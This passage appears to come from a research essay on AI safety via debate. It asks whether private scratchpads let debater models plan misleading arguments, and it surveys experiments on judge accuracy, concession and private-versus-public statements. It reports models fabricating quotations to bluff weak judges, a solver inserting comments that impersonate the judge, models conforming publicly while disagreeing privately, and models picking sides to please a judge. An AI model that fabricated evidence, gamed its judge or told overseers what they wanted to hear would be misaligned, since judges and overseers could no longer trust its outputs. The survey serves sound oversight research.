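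An older example comes from markets. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers people who trade claims on next year's corn, which will be plentiful in one kind of weather and scarce in another. If only one trader learns the weather in advance, that trader can sell the claims that will turn out to be worthless. In the paper's numerical example, this raises the trader's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns the weather, prices adjust at once and everyone's expected utility stays at 9.54.

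An announcement can even make everyone worse off when the traders own different things. Suppose one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's does well in dry years. Before they know the weather, both would gladly agree to share their harvests. Once they know that the year will be wet, the first farmer has no reason to share. Hirshleifer concludes that risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. If they could also use the news to decide what to plant, that benefit would count in favor of the announcement. The farmers' game isn't zero-sum, because insurance benefits them both.

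Openness can also help both players in such games, for example when agents cooperate by reading each other's code. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) find that almost every combination is possible: extra information can benefit everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. They find that zero-sum games avoid these odd results only if the players share common beliefs. Two debaters might break that condition without anyone noticing if each is confident that the judge prefers its own style of argument. They would then have different beliefs about the same judge, even though their rewards add up to a constant.

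### Fixing the lie in advance

A debater can be free to change its plan without hiding anything. Irving and colleagues tested the value of this freedom in a 2018 experiment with digit images, before language models were good enough to debate.

In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, up to four or six in total. They couldn't lie about a pixel, and they could reveal only nonzero ones. The judge was a small neural network trained on random pixels, from which it identified 48.2 per cent of digits with four pixels and 59.4 per cent with six. A search program chose both players' pixels by testing 10,000 continuations per move against the judge itself.

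In one version, the liar publicly named a wrong digit before the first pixel and couldn't change it later (a precommitment). In the other version, it named no digit. The table shows how often the honest player won in each.

| Pixels | First to move | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
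| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment helped the honest player by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. The liar could still choose its lie well, because the program played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and the liar won overall if it won any of them.

The rule for winning also differed between the versions. With precommitment, the judge compared only the two digits that the players had named. Without it, the judge chose among all ten, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. If the true digit was a 5, the liar could reveal pixels that suited both a 3 and an 8, and win if the judge rated either one above the 5. This is equivalent to letting the liar name its digit after the last pixel, when it would choose the wrong digit that the judge rated highest.

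The experiment compared a lie fixed before play with one chosen after it. It didn't test secrecy, since both players saw the image and every pixel as it appeared. The liar without precommitment had no digit to conceal from its opponent, much like the number-guessing host that never settles on a number.

The two-story debate separates these conditions. If the dishonest debater must announce its story before the honest one prepares, it wins 20 per cent of the time. If it must fix its story but can keep it hidden, for instance by publishing a hash of it, it wins 45 per cent of the time. If it can choose its story after the rebuttal, it wins 70 per cent of the time. Irving and colleagues didn't run a digit experiment with a sealed label, which would have measured the effect of a fixed but hidden choice.

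Most later debate experiments already include a form of precommitment, since they assign each debater an answer that everyone can see. In the lighthouse case, the dishonest debater can't switch from "the oil had run out" to a third explanation of the dark lamp, but it can still choose its supporting story, including how to explain the cans.

The effect of move order also hints at the value of reacting to the opponent. Without precommitment, the honest player's win rate was 14 to 17 percentage points higher when it moved second. With precommitment, the difference was about 3 points. The second player sees each of the opponent's pixels before responding and also makes the final move, so the experiment can't separate the two advantages.

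### When truth-telling wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalise the digit game into a formal model. A world comes from a known probability distribution, and both debaters see all of it. They choose answers to a question at the same time, then take turns making arguments. The judge then runs one experiment to check something about the world. The debaters receive opposite payoffs, and the higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome. The debate error is the distance between that outcome and the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the error is zero in every possible world whenever both debaters play an equilibrium strategy.

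The paper studies a simple version called feature debate. The world is an infinite list of features w₁, w₂ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. Each debater gets N arguments, and each argument reveals one feature. The judge then estimates the answer as f̂, the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features. If the debaters answer a₁ and a₂, debater 1 scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, so the debater whose answer is closer to f̂ scores higher.

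Several assumptions make the judge's task easier than it would be in practice. Debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge also knows the true distribution of worlds and updates on each feature without error. But the judge naively treats the features as if they had turned up by chance, without considering why a debater chose to show one rather than another.

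If f depends on at most N features, either debater has time to reveal all of them alone, so the judge ends up with the right value whatever the opponent does. If f depends on N + 1 features, the judge can be wrong. For some questions the error in the worst world is 1, the largest possible, and for some the error averages one half.

Kovařík and Carey describe three ways a debate can go wrong, and the lighthouse example can illustrate all three. Suppose all four cans are full, the judge gives each unopened can an even chance of being full, and each debater may open two.

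- In an unfair debate, one side needs a longer argument than the other. If the question is whether all four cans are full, the honest debater opens two, and the judge puts the chance that the other two are also full at 25 per cent. The dishonest debater only has to spend its turns on something else.
- In an unstable debate, the outcome stays open until the end. If the question is whether the number of full cans is odd, the judge stays at 50 per cent until somebody opens the last can. If the judge instead expects nearly every can to be empty, each full can reverses a confident verdict, and the debater who speaks last can win.
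- In a debate with distracting evidence, a misleading point takes effort to clear up. The dishonest debater reveals that the cellar was locked that night, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that Quill had the key. Enough points like this use up the judge's patience.

None of these failures depends on a debater hiding its plan from the opponent. Both debaters know everything about the world and hear every argument before they reply. As in chess, a perfect debater could announce its whole strategy for the argument phase without hurting its chances. If both debaters played perfectly, letting them read each other's scratchpads therefore couldn't fix an unfair question. Real debaters don't play perfectly, so seeing the opponent's plan might still keep them from wasting a turn.

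The model also gives a way to spot an unreliable debate from outside. Let δ be the gap between the judge's final estimate when the debater arguing for a high value speaks last and when that debater speaks first. With optimal play, the debate can't guarantee an error smaller than δ/2. If swapping the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. The digit experiment fits this rule of thumb, since the honest player won less often in the versions with larger order effects.

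Debate works much better on questions where the pieces of evidence are statistically independent given the true answer. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, regardless of order, so each debater presents its N strongest pieces. Suppose the honest debater has evidence worth factors of 8, 4 and 2, the dishonest debater has two pieces that each halve the odds, and each may present two. A judge who starts at even odds ends at 8 to 1 for the honest side, compared with 16 to 1 if all the evidence were presented. The error comes only from the evidence each side leaves out. If debaters lead with their strongest points, the judge can also stop once the trailing side can no longer catch up.

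Debate also does well when later details matter less and less. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, and feature i can change the answer by at most L/2ⁱ. If each debater makes N arguments, the error is at most L/2ᵏ, where k is √N rounded down. That limit is L/8 with nine arguments per debater and about L/1,000 with a hundred.

Feature debate leaves out the abstract claims that real debaters make, such as "Quill meant to stop the smugglers". Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to debate's success, because each one commits the debater to something that later evidence can contradict, and a debater who describes the real world will find it easier to stay consistent. They also warn about rewards that aren't zero-sum. If both debaters earn a reward whenever both answers look good, each has a reason not to tell the judge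 about the other's faults.

Privacy between the debaters matters at one point in the model, when they choose their answers. If the speaking order is random, neither gains by hiding its choice. But if the order is known in advance, the second speaker has an advantage equal to the distance between the two answers. Its best strategy is to toss a coin between the two ends of the range δ, which earns it δ/2 on average. The first speaker can answer in the middle and reveal this without losing anything. If it could see how the coin landed, it would choose the same end, and the second speaker's advantage would disappear.

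## Planning a misleading argument in private

In the two-story game, the dishonest debater knows that both of its stories are false and picks one for its effect on the judge. A real model that has to defend a wrong answer might do the same, or it might have misread the text and believe its own argument.

A debater plans a misleading argument when it has reason to think its answer is false, chooses evidence or framing for its effect on the judge, and doesn't reveal that choice in its speech. The debater must have registered the reason, which it might show by writing it in the scratchpad or by giving the other answer when asked neutrally. Overlooking a sentence in the story isn't enough, or every careless mistake would count as deceit. Being assigned an answer isn't a reason to think it false either. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt apart from the answer to defend, so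 neither could tell from its instructions which of them was wrong.

People who object to private scratchpads may be claiming that privacy lets models plan misleading arguments, that models do plan them, or that this planning makes judges less accurate. A prompt can show that a debater has room to plan, and a log of its scratchpad can show what it planned. Showing how the planning affected the judge requires comparing verdicts.

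### Belief, omission and falsehood

Suppose the dishonest debater in the lighthouse debate reads carelessly and thinks the four cans were empty. It then believes that the oil had run out, and argues for that. It still has the role of dishonest debater, but it isn't planning to mislead anyone.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* criticises earlier debate experiments for ignoring whether debaters believe what they argue. A debater is lying only if it believes its claim is false, and one that sincerely believes the wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than arguing honestly, which a debate between two sincere models doesn't test.

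Sincere mistakes may be common. Arnesen and colleagues let a debater choose which answer to defend, and it picked the correct one on 66 per cent of questions. Judges reached the right verdict in 82.5 per cent of debates on those questions and 65.7 per cent on the rest. The choice is only a rough sign of belief, because Arnesen and colleagues had trained this model to argue, not to answer questions. If it is roughly right, then on about a third of the questions the dishonest debater was sincere and the honest debater had reason to reject the case it was making. By the definition above, such an honest debater could plan a misleading argument and still push the judge towards the truth.

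The debater that leaves out a damaging quotation is harder to classify. The lighthouse debater's scratchpad shows that it left out the cans on purpose, so its argument counts as planned. The speech alone wouldn't show this, because any short speech about a long story leaves out nearly everything, and a debater that never noticed the cans could have written the same one.

A debater that says the cans held paraffin when it knows they held oil is lying, but it may not have planned the lie. It may have thought of paraffin mid-sentence because it needed a reply to the point about the cans. The lie counts as planned if something earlier shows the debater choosing it, such as the note in its first scratchpad to say "paraffin" if the cans came up. A lie is easier to catch than an omission because anyone with the story can check the claim against it.

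### Prompts that ask for hidden strategy

Standard debate prompts tell debaters to plan where the judge can't see. Khan and colleagues told them to "Select the best quotes from the story to use in your argument" while thinking, and to "focus on clarity and persuasiveness" in the part the judge would read. By the third round, debaters had to list the opponent's criticisms and then work out the best reply.

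None of this advice is an instruction to deceive, and the honest debater gets it too. But the "best" quotations are the ones that best support the assigned answer. A debater that knows its answer is wrong and follows the advice will choose evidence for its effect and keep that selection process in its scratchpad, which is enough to meet the definition.

Khan and colleagues went further in some prompts, telling consultants, and debaters whose judge could ask questions, that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The prompt for ordinary debates doesn't contain this line. Human judges were equally accurate in both kinds of debate, so the line may have done little harm, or the judge's questions may have offset its effect.

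In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues based their prompts on these where they could, and they too state that "the thinking is private".

Khan and colleagues also strengthened their debaters by sampling up to 32 versions of each speech and keeping the one that a second model rated most persuasive. They removed the scratchpad before the rating because the second model was standing in for the judge. The procedure therefore favoured any private plan that led to a persuasive speech, whether the plan was to explain the evidence well or to hide it. Training against a judge has a similar effect when the reward depends only on the visible argument.

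Almost by definition, private reasoning lets a debater plan a misleading argument unseen, but the debater may not need the privacy. A model can pick a quotation for its effect without writing down why, and making every scratchpad visible would not prevent that.

### With and without a scratchpad

The early experiments went fairly well for judges even though the debaters planned in private. In the main results of Khan and colleagues, judges were right this often:

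| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants were poor at defending wrong answers at first, so selecting for persuasion let them find deceptive approaches, with no opponent there to expose them.

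Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them. They also let a model choose its own side. The judge found the model equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong when it argued alone, but accepted wrong choices less often when an opponent replied. A model that argues for a wrong answer it chose resembles the debater that misread the cans, so this result is more about catching mistakes than catching plans to mislead.

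Arnesen and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, by having it debate copies of itself and rewarding speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version from before self-play. The trained debater also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. A consultant trained in the same way quoted less as training went on, and by the end 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

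We can't tell from these results what the scratchpads contributed, because the studies didn't vary the debaters' reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested chain-of-thought reasoning only in the judges, where it made little difference. Arnesen and colleagues compared stages of training, reward formulas, and debates of one and two turns.

Khan and colleagues compared debaters with and without a scratchpad. They started from a prompt without a scratchpad, a list of judging criteria or a message in which the debater restates its side, then added these parts one at a time. They held a tournament between the four resulting prompts, using 291 questions and GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The scratchpad made both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo clearly better at winning. For GPT-4-Turbo, it helped more than either of the other additions.

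They reported this gain as an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and not as judge accuracy. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A model can have one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. When it debates a copy of itself, the gap between these two ratings determines how often the judge is right. With a gap of 200 points, the judge is right 76 per cent of the time.

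Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scratchpad adds 60 points to a debater's rating. If only the honest side gains, the gap grows to 260 and judge accuracy rises to 82 per cent. If only the dishonest side gains, the gap shrinks to 140 and accuracy falls to 69 per cent. If both sides gain 60 points, accuracy stays at 76 per cent. The tournament had each debater argue both sides and averaged the results, so the debater's overall rating would go up in every case. A higher rating therefore doesn't show whether scratchpads help or hurt judges.

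Khan and colleagues' main tournament gives some reason for optimism, because across its 20 debaters, a higher overall rating went with higher judge accuracy. But all the debaters had scratchpads, and they differed in the underlying model and in how much selection their speeches went through, so the pattern may not apply to adding a scratchpad.

The tournament also tested the effect of having a scratchpad, which is different from the effect of keeping it private. Removing the thinking stage removes the extra computation and the advice about what to think through, along with any secrets. To isolate privacy, an experimenter would have to keep the scratchpad and change who can read it.

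### Evidence that models plan to mislead

The best evidence that debaters plan misleading arguments in private would be scratchpads in which they write that their answer is wrong and then decide what to hide. The debate experiments here mostly analyse speeches and verdicts, so they provide indirect evidence about planning.

Khan and colleagues investigated all 161 cases, out of 953, in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74 per cent of the consultancies among these, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Often, the consultant had quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. If the judge asked about contrary evidence and heard of none, either none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

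A consultant that planned its omissions could produce this transcript, but one that only followed the prompt's instruction to look for quotations supporting its side would produce much the same transcript without ever deciding to hide anything. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask a copy of the consultant which passage most damages its answer. If the copy can name the passage and the consultant still keeps it from the judge, carelessness is a poor explanation.

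In a debate, the honest debater can supply the quotation that the liar left out, but often failed to. Poor choice of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 67 per cent of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, which suggests that many omissions succeed more because of the honest debater's weakness than the liar's skill.

The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides stronger evidence of falsehood that looks deliberate. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver and the critic on mathematics problems, and a smaller frozen model judged whether each final answer was correct. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic came to rely on what they call "audacious bluffs", which easily swayed the judge. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or accused the solver of misreading the problem, using bold type and capital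 letters for emphasis.

The critic had the solution in front of it, so it could have checked whether a quotation was false. It probably could have learned to tell good solutions from bad ones too. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic's role separately and rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so. When it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it made slow progress. Bluffing may have been the easier way for the critic to win.

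Training produced the same adversarial nitpicking in critics with different prompts. Some were told to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and others were told to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

Still, a model that has been rewarded for a bluff thousands of times may not need to plan it. When the solver trained alone against the judge, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. Behaviour that appears regardless of the problem looks more like a habit than a decision made each time. The critic's bluffs may also be a habit, and its private reasoning might contain a decision to deceive, a confused belief that the solution was wrong, or nothing relevant.

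The 2025 study of beliefs comes closer to showing a choice. The researchers put 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times and counted its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded every question on which any model's answer changed, leaving 145.

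Before a debate, each model read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own belief, then chose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like. They were therefore willing, for the likely effect on a listener, to argue for something they had reason to reject. This meets most of the definition of planning a misleading argument. However, the researchers had told the models that the aim was to persuade, and choosing a side openly isn't the same as hiding evidence.

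The choice may even have made them less persuasive. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't have that outlook. It was told to be objective, and it found models more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Oddly, another model that compared the arguments in pairs gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. Perhaps a model defending a view it doesn't hold writes a more careful argument that is still easier to beat.

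The researchers measured the models' beliefs from repeated answers, and their description of the method doesn't mention a scratchpad. They ran the models with default settings, under which o3 reasons privately before it replies. The questions were subjective, so they had no correct answers against which to measure judge accuracy.

Models choose arguments for their effect, and training can teach them to state falsehoods that a judge will accept. These studies don't establish how often a debater first writes down that its answer is wrong. Experiments that compare private statements with public ones, including the bets that debaters place on their own chances of winning, give more direct evidence.

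### Debaters that give themselves away

A debater that is told to win and given a private place to plan may still fail to deceive anyone. Khan and colleagues found that debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when the prompt told them not to. The researchers attribute this to RLHF, which tends to reward honesty.

They also tried giving the debater with the wrong answer its own prompt, with tips on deception. Judges became more accurate, in most cases because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. Telling a model to deceive also tells it that its side is false, and these models tended to disclose that.

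Concessions make a debate protocol look better than it is. If the dishonest debater always gives up, judge accuracy is 100 per cent, but only because the model has revealed the answer. That wouldn't help with a model that didn't know the answer or didn't want to reveal it. Khan and colleagues therefore chose prompts by how often debaters won and not by how often judges were right, and put a good deal of work into reducing concessions:

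- They had the debater's side of the conversation begin with a statement of which answer it would defend.
- They used the most tempting wrong answer to each question, because a long story usually contains some quotations in its favour.
- When a critic model suggested improvements to a speech, they told the debater that it could ignore any that would weaken its case.

Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led it to concede on another 3 per cent of questions. In subjects such as mathematics, where few facts support a wrong answer, models often conceded or pointed out the errors they had just put into their own solutions.

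The same thing happened in the 2026 training experiment when Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training, it made inexplicable leaps of logic or jumped to a final answer that its own working didn't support. Sometimes it revealed its instructions outright, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A critic they had told to mislead the judge was vague and pedantic, and it sometimes missed blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics.

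These failures show how much skill a successful deception takes. The debater has to know the truth well enough to avoid it, invent an alternative that fits the evidence the judge will see, and write as though the alternative were all it knew. A scratchpad may help with the planning, but the debater still has to keep what it wrote there out of its speech. Writing "the cans sink my answer" in private may even make the thought more likely to slip out. The results of Khan and colleagues' tournament can't rule this out for the dishonest side, because they average the two sides together.

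The failures may also reflect a tendency to concede more than a lack of ability. In the 2026 experiment, ordinary critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. Results from debaters that concede are therefore a poor guide to how well judges would do against debaters trained to win.

Training didn't always make the models more deceptive, however. The solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, apparently because correct solutions won votes more easily. Its peak accuracy came close to that of an ordinary solver. The critic told to mislead had no such incentive to change. Facing the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge kept accepting them. Both players were the same model with the same private space for reasoning, but the strategy that training rewarded depended on the role.

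### The effect on the judge

Even if debaters plan to mislead judges, the judges may not be fooled. Khan and colleagues tested part of this by restricting what debaters could present. Judges were most accurate when debaters could offer only quotations, less accurate when debaters could add arguments, and least accurate when debaters could offer only arguments, without verified quotations. Choosing which passages to show apparently helped the dishonest side less than explaining what the passages meant. Judges who saw only quotations also missed any useful explanation from the honest debater but were still more accurate, so on balance the explanations did more harm than good.

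Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested framing on human judges. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases:

- anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one heard first
- a tendency to overlook logical fallacies
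- a preference for technical language
- a preference for longer answers

A debater in the lighthouse case might say that "fuel reserves were demonstrably exhausted" instead of saying that the oil had run out. The debaters were told not to invent facts, and the manipulated side could be arguing for either the culprit or an innocent suspect.

Each of 369 people read one of 68 debates and named the guilty party. The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used the manipulation and how often they chose it when its opponent did. The estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

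This is good evidence that deliberate framing can sway a human judge in a debate. It is weaker evidence about debaters with private scratchpads, because Liu and colleagues' software gave the debater a hidden plan for each speech, with the points to make and the style to use. The experiment didn't test whether a model would think of such a plan on its own.

Two features of the design may also have made the manipulation look more effective than it would be in a live debate. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the original version, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or empty jargon. They also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

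A shift towards the side using manipulation also doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. When the side with the true culprit used the manipulation, the shift made judges more accurate. Accuracy falls overall only if dishonest debaters use such tactics more often or more effectively than honest ones. Dishonest debaters might do so, since honest ones have better evidence to rely on, but the opposite is possible if dishonest debaters keep conceding.

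In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues compared human judges with weaker AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology in three turns of up to 100 words. One topic was supersonic airliners, which some judges initially believed had never flown. The study involved 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by model judges. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after they read the arguments.

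| Judge and format | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

The researchers did not prompt the model judges in the table to hold a particular belief beforehand. In most of the other settings, model judges showed no gain comparable to that of people. Debate can therefore help human judges even when a capable advocate argues for the wrong answer, although more than 40 per cent of them still ended up wrong.

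When groups of similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words. The rule made for a proper contest, but the debates don't show how these models would have behaved without it. The paper also doesn't describe a scratchpad for the debaters or compare planned arguments with unplanned ones.

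The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the most encouraging for private reasoning. The solver reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 per cent when it trained against a critic, 72.6 per cent when it trained alone, and 77.3 per cent when it trained on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training alone and training on the true answers. Its larger benefit was to make the gains last. The judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate without a critic, and the solver's accuracy declined after its peak, but both held up for much longer when a critic was present. The players hid their reasoning in every version, so hidden reasoning is at least compatible with a judge that stays reliable.

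This stability depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In early trials without the limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. However, the limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle but valid objection.

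The critic instructed to mislead provides the closest test of whether planned deception harms the judge. Its fabricated errors made the weakened judge's verdicts less reliable than an ordinary critic's comments did, although the solver's peak accuracy was about the same. The two critics had different instructions, but both reasoned in private. The comparison therefore shows that misleading criticism can damage judgment, but it doesn't show whether hiding the plan made the damage worse.

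So there is evidence that some misleading arguments work on some judges, but not that private planning lowers judge accuracy overall. Comparing debates with and without a plan to mislead in a scratchpad wouldn't show whether it does. A debater is most likely to notice that its answer is wrong when the evidence against it is obvious, as with the four full cans, and that is also when an opponent can most easily convince the judge. Judges could therefore be more accurate in debates with a written plan to deceive than in debates without one, even if every plan made the judge somewhat more likely to err. The comparison would also miss arguments whose flaws neither debater can find.

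## What models say in private and in public

If a debater's scratchpad contradicts its speech, the debater may be deceiving the judge, but the two texts may also differ because they answer different questions or address different readers. Researchers have compared private and public text in staged conversations, debates, and games that reward players for hiding something.

### Off the record

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of a model discuss a decision for five rounds. The decision was whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript for publication. Each copy had a role that gave it a reason to favour one side, but nobody told it to persuade, agree or win. Before each public statement, the copy answered the same question privately and was told that the other participant would never see the answer.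 The private and public answers each began with one of two labels, such as "endorse" or "do not endorse", so the researchers could count how often the labels differed.

The experiment put ten models through the three decisions in five conditions, with five repeats of each, for a total of 750 runs. One condition added no background. Two used a past or expected event to give the participants more reason to stick to their roles. The other two used a past or expected event to give one participant something to lose by disagreeing openly, such as its career.

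With no added background, this participant's two labels differed on 2.8 per cent of turns. They differed on 39.9 per cent when it had something to lose by disagreeing. With background that supported its role, they differed on only 0.5 per cent, so a longer prompt alone doesn't produce the gap. The model explained the difference in some of its off-the-record answers. In one promotion case, it wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still thought the evidence for promotion was insufficient.

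Models varied widely around the average. When the cost was tied to a past event, the labels differed on 92 per cent of turns for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table covers the condition where the cost lay in the future. "Agrees" means the pressured participant took the other's side.

| Model | Agrees in public | Agrees off the record | Labels differ |
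|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

The pressure changed Flash-Lite's and Claude's private answers as well as their public ones. With no added background, Flash-Lite took the other side off the record on only 10.7 per cent of turns, and Claude on 1.3 per cent. A model that gives in completely both in private and in public has no gap between its answers, so the last column doesn't show that Flash-Lite is the most honest model.

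Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues claim only that the models' output changes with the audience. They don't assume that the off-the-record text shows what a model really believes, and call it "not a privileged readout of belief". This seems right, because a promise of confidentiality is also a cue. Fiction and memoirs often show people who go along with the boss and complain afterwards, and a model given that scene may simply write the complaint.

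The model also couldn't use the off-the-record answer as a scratchpad to plan its public statement, because the system saved the answer but didn't show it to the model again.

### Private answers can be the worse ones

Other studies of groups find similar public conformity. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), experimenters gave agents from eight models a private opinion that opposed a group norm, and the agents conformed in public 64 to 94 per cent of the time. Because the experimenters supplied the opinion, the gap is between two parts of the prompt. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents from nine models instead reached their own private decisions before seeing ambiguous signals from their peers. They often abandoned reliable judgments because they misread what the others privately thought.

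Models can also give a false answer more often in private than in public. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, put ten agents in a chat about a factual question for 16 rounds. Three of the ten kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other seven the question in a separate call hidden from the group. These agents gave the false answer in private on 51.6 per cent of turns but endorsed it in the chat on only 19.7 per cent. In the chat, they mostly hedged or ignored the claim.

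Huang and colleagues had privately asked each agent for an answer based on its knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have been summarising the chat. They then went back to the last round and asked the same agents for their own view. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 per cent. The size of the gap between private and public answers is less certain, because a model labelled the chat messages and may have missed implicit endorsements.

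What agents say in public also seems to be linked to later changes in their private answers. Huang and colleagues studied agents that had the correct answer and spoke first in a round. After the round, 1.8 per cent of those that had corrected the false claim gave the false answer privately, compared with 27.8 per cent of those that had endorsed it. Endorsing the claim may not have caused the switch, since an agent already close to switching would be more likely to endorse it. But a debater has to endorse its assigned answer in every speech, so by the third round its private text may partly reflect its own advocacy.

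### Bets on winning

Debaters become surer of themselves as they argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate copies of themselves on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, a debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a private scratchpad. The bets were private in one set of 60 debates and visible to both debaters in another 60.

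| | Private bets | Public bets |
|---|---|---|
| Average opening bet | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| Average closing bet | 75.2 | 74.2 |
| Bet doesn't match the reasoning, where the reasoning gave a number | 17.6% | 20.4% |
| Bet exceeds the confidence in the reasoning, all cases | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The opening bets hardly differ between private and public (p = 0.708). A debater facing its own copy should bet about 50 on average, but these models bet 75 by the end. They are just as overconfident when the opponent can't see the bet, so they aren't betting high to intimidate the other side.

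Prasad and Nguyen suggest that the mismatch is higher with public bets because models adjust their bets strategically. The evidence for this is thin. Only 40 to 50 per cent of the explanations contained a number, and each condition had at most 360 bets, so the 2.8-point difference has a standard error of at least about four points. The mismatch also varies more between conditions with private bets than between private and public ones. It was 9.4 per cent when different models debated each other in private. When all bets are counted, including those whose explanations gave no number, models bet above their reasoning slightly less often in public.

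The mismatches themselves may not be misreports. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each bet fitted its explanation, and its instructions described rules under which the loser's stake goes to the winner. Suppose a debater thinks it will win with probability p, bets b, and faces an opponent's bet of o. If winning returns its stake and adds the opponent's, its expected gain is

p·o − (1 − p)·b,

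which is highest when b is zero. If winning also pays it an extra amount equal to its own bet, the expected gain is p·o + (2p − 1)·b, and it should bet everything whenever it thinks it's the favourite. Neither rule rewards a debater for betting its actual probability. A debater that writes "about 60 per cent" and bets 75 may be confused about the rules, gambling, or bluffing.

Prasad and Nguyen quote models that openly describe a strategic bet, so strategic adjustment happens, but it's too rare or too small to change the averages.

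### Games that reward concealment

In the party game Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team. They kill someone each night, and each day everyone argues about whom to vote out. The hostile players win by surviving until they match the others in number, so they need to lie or at least avoid suspicion.

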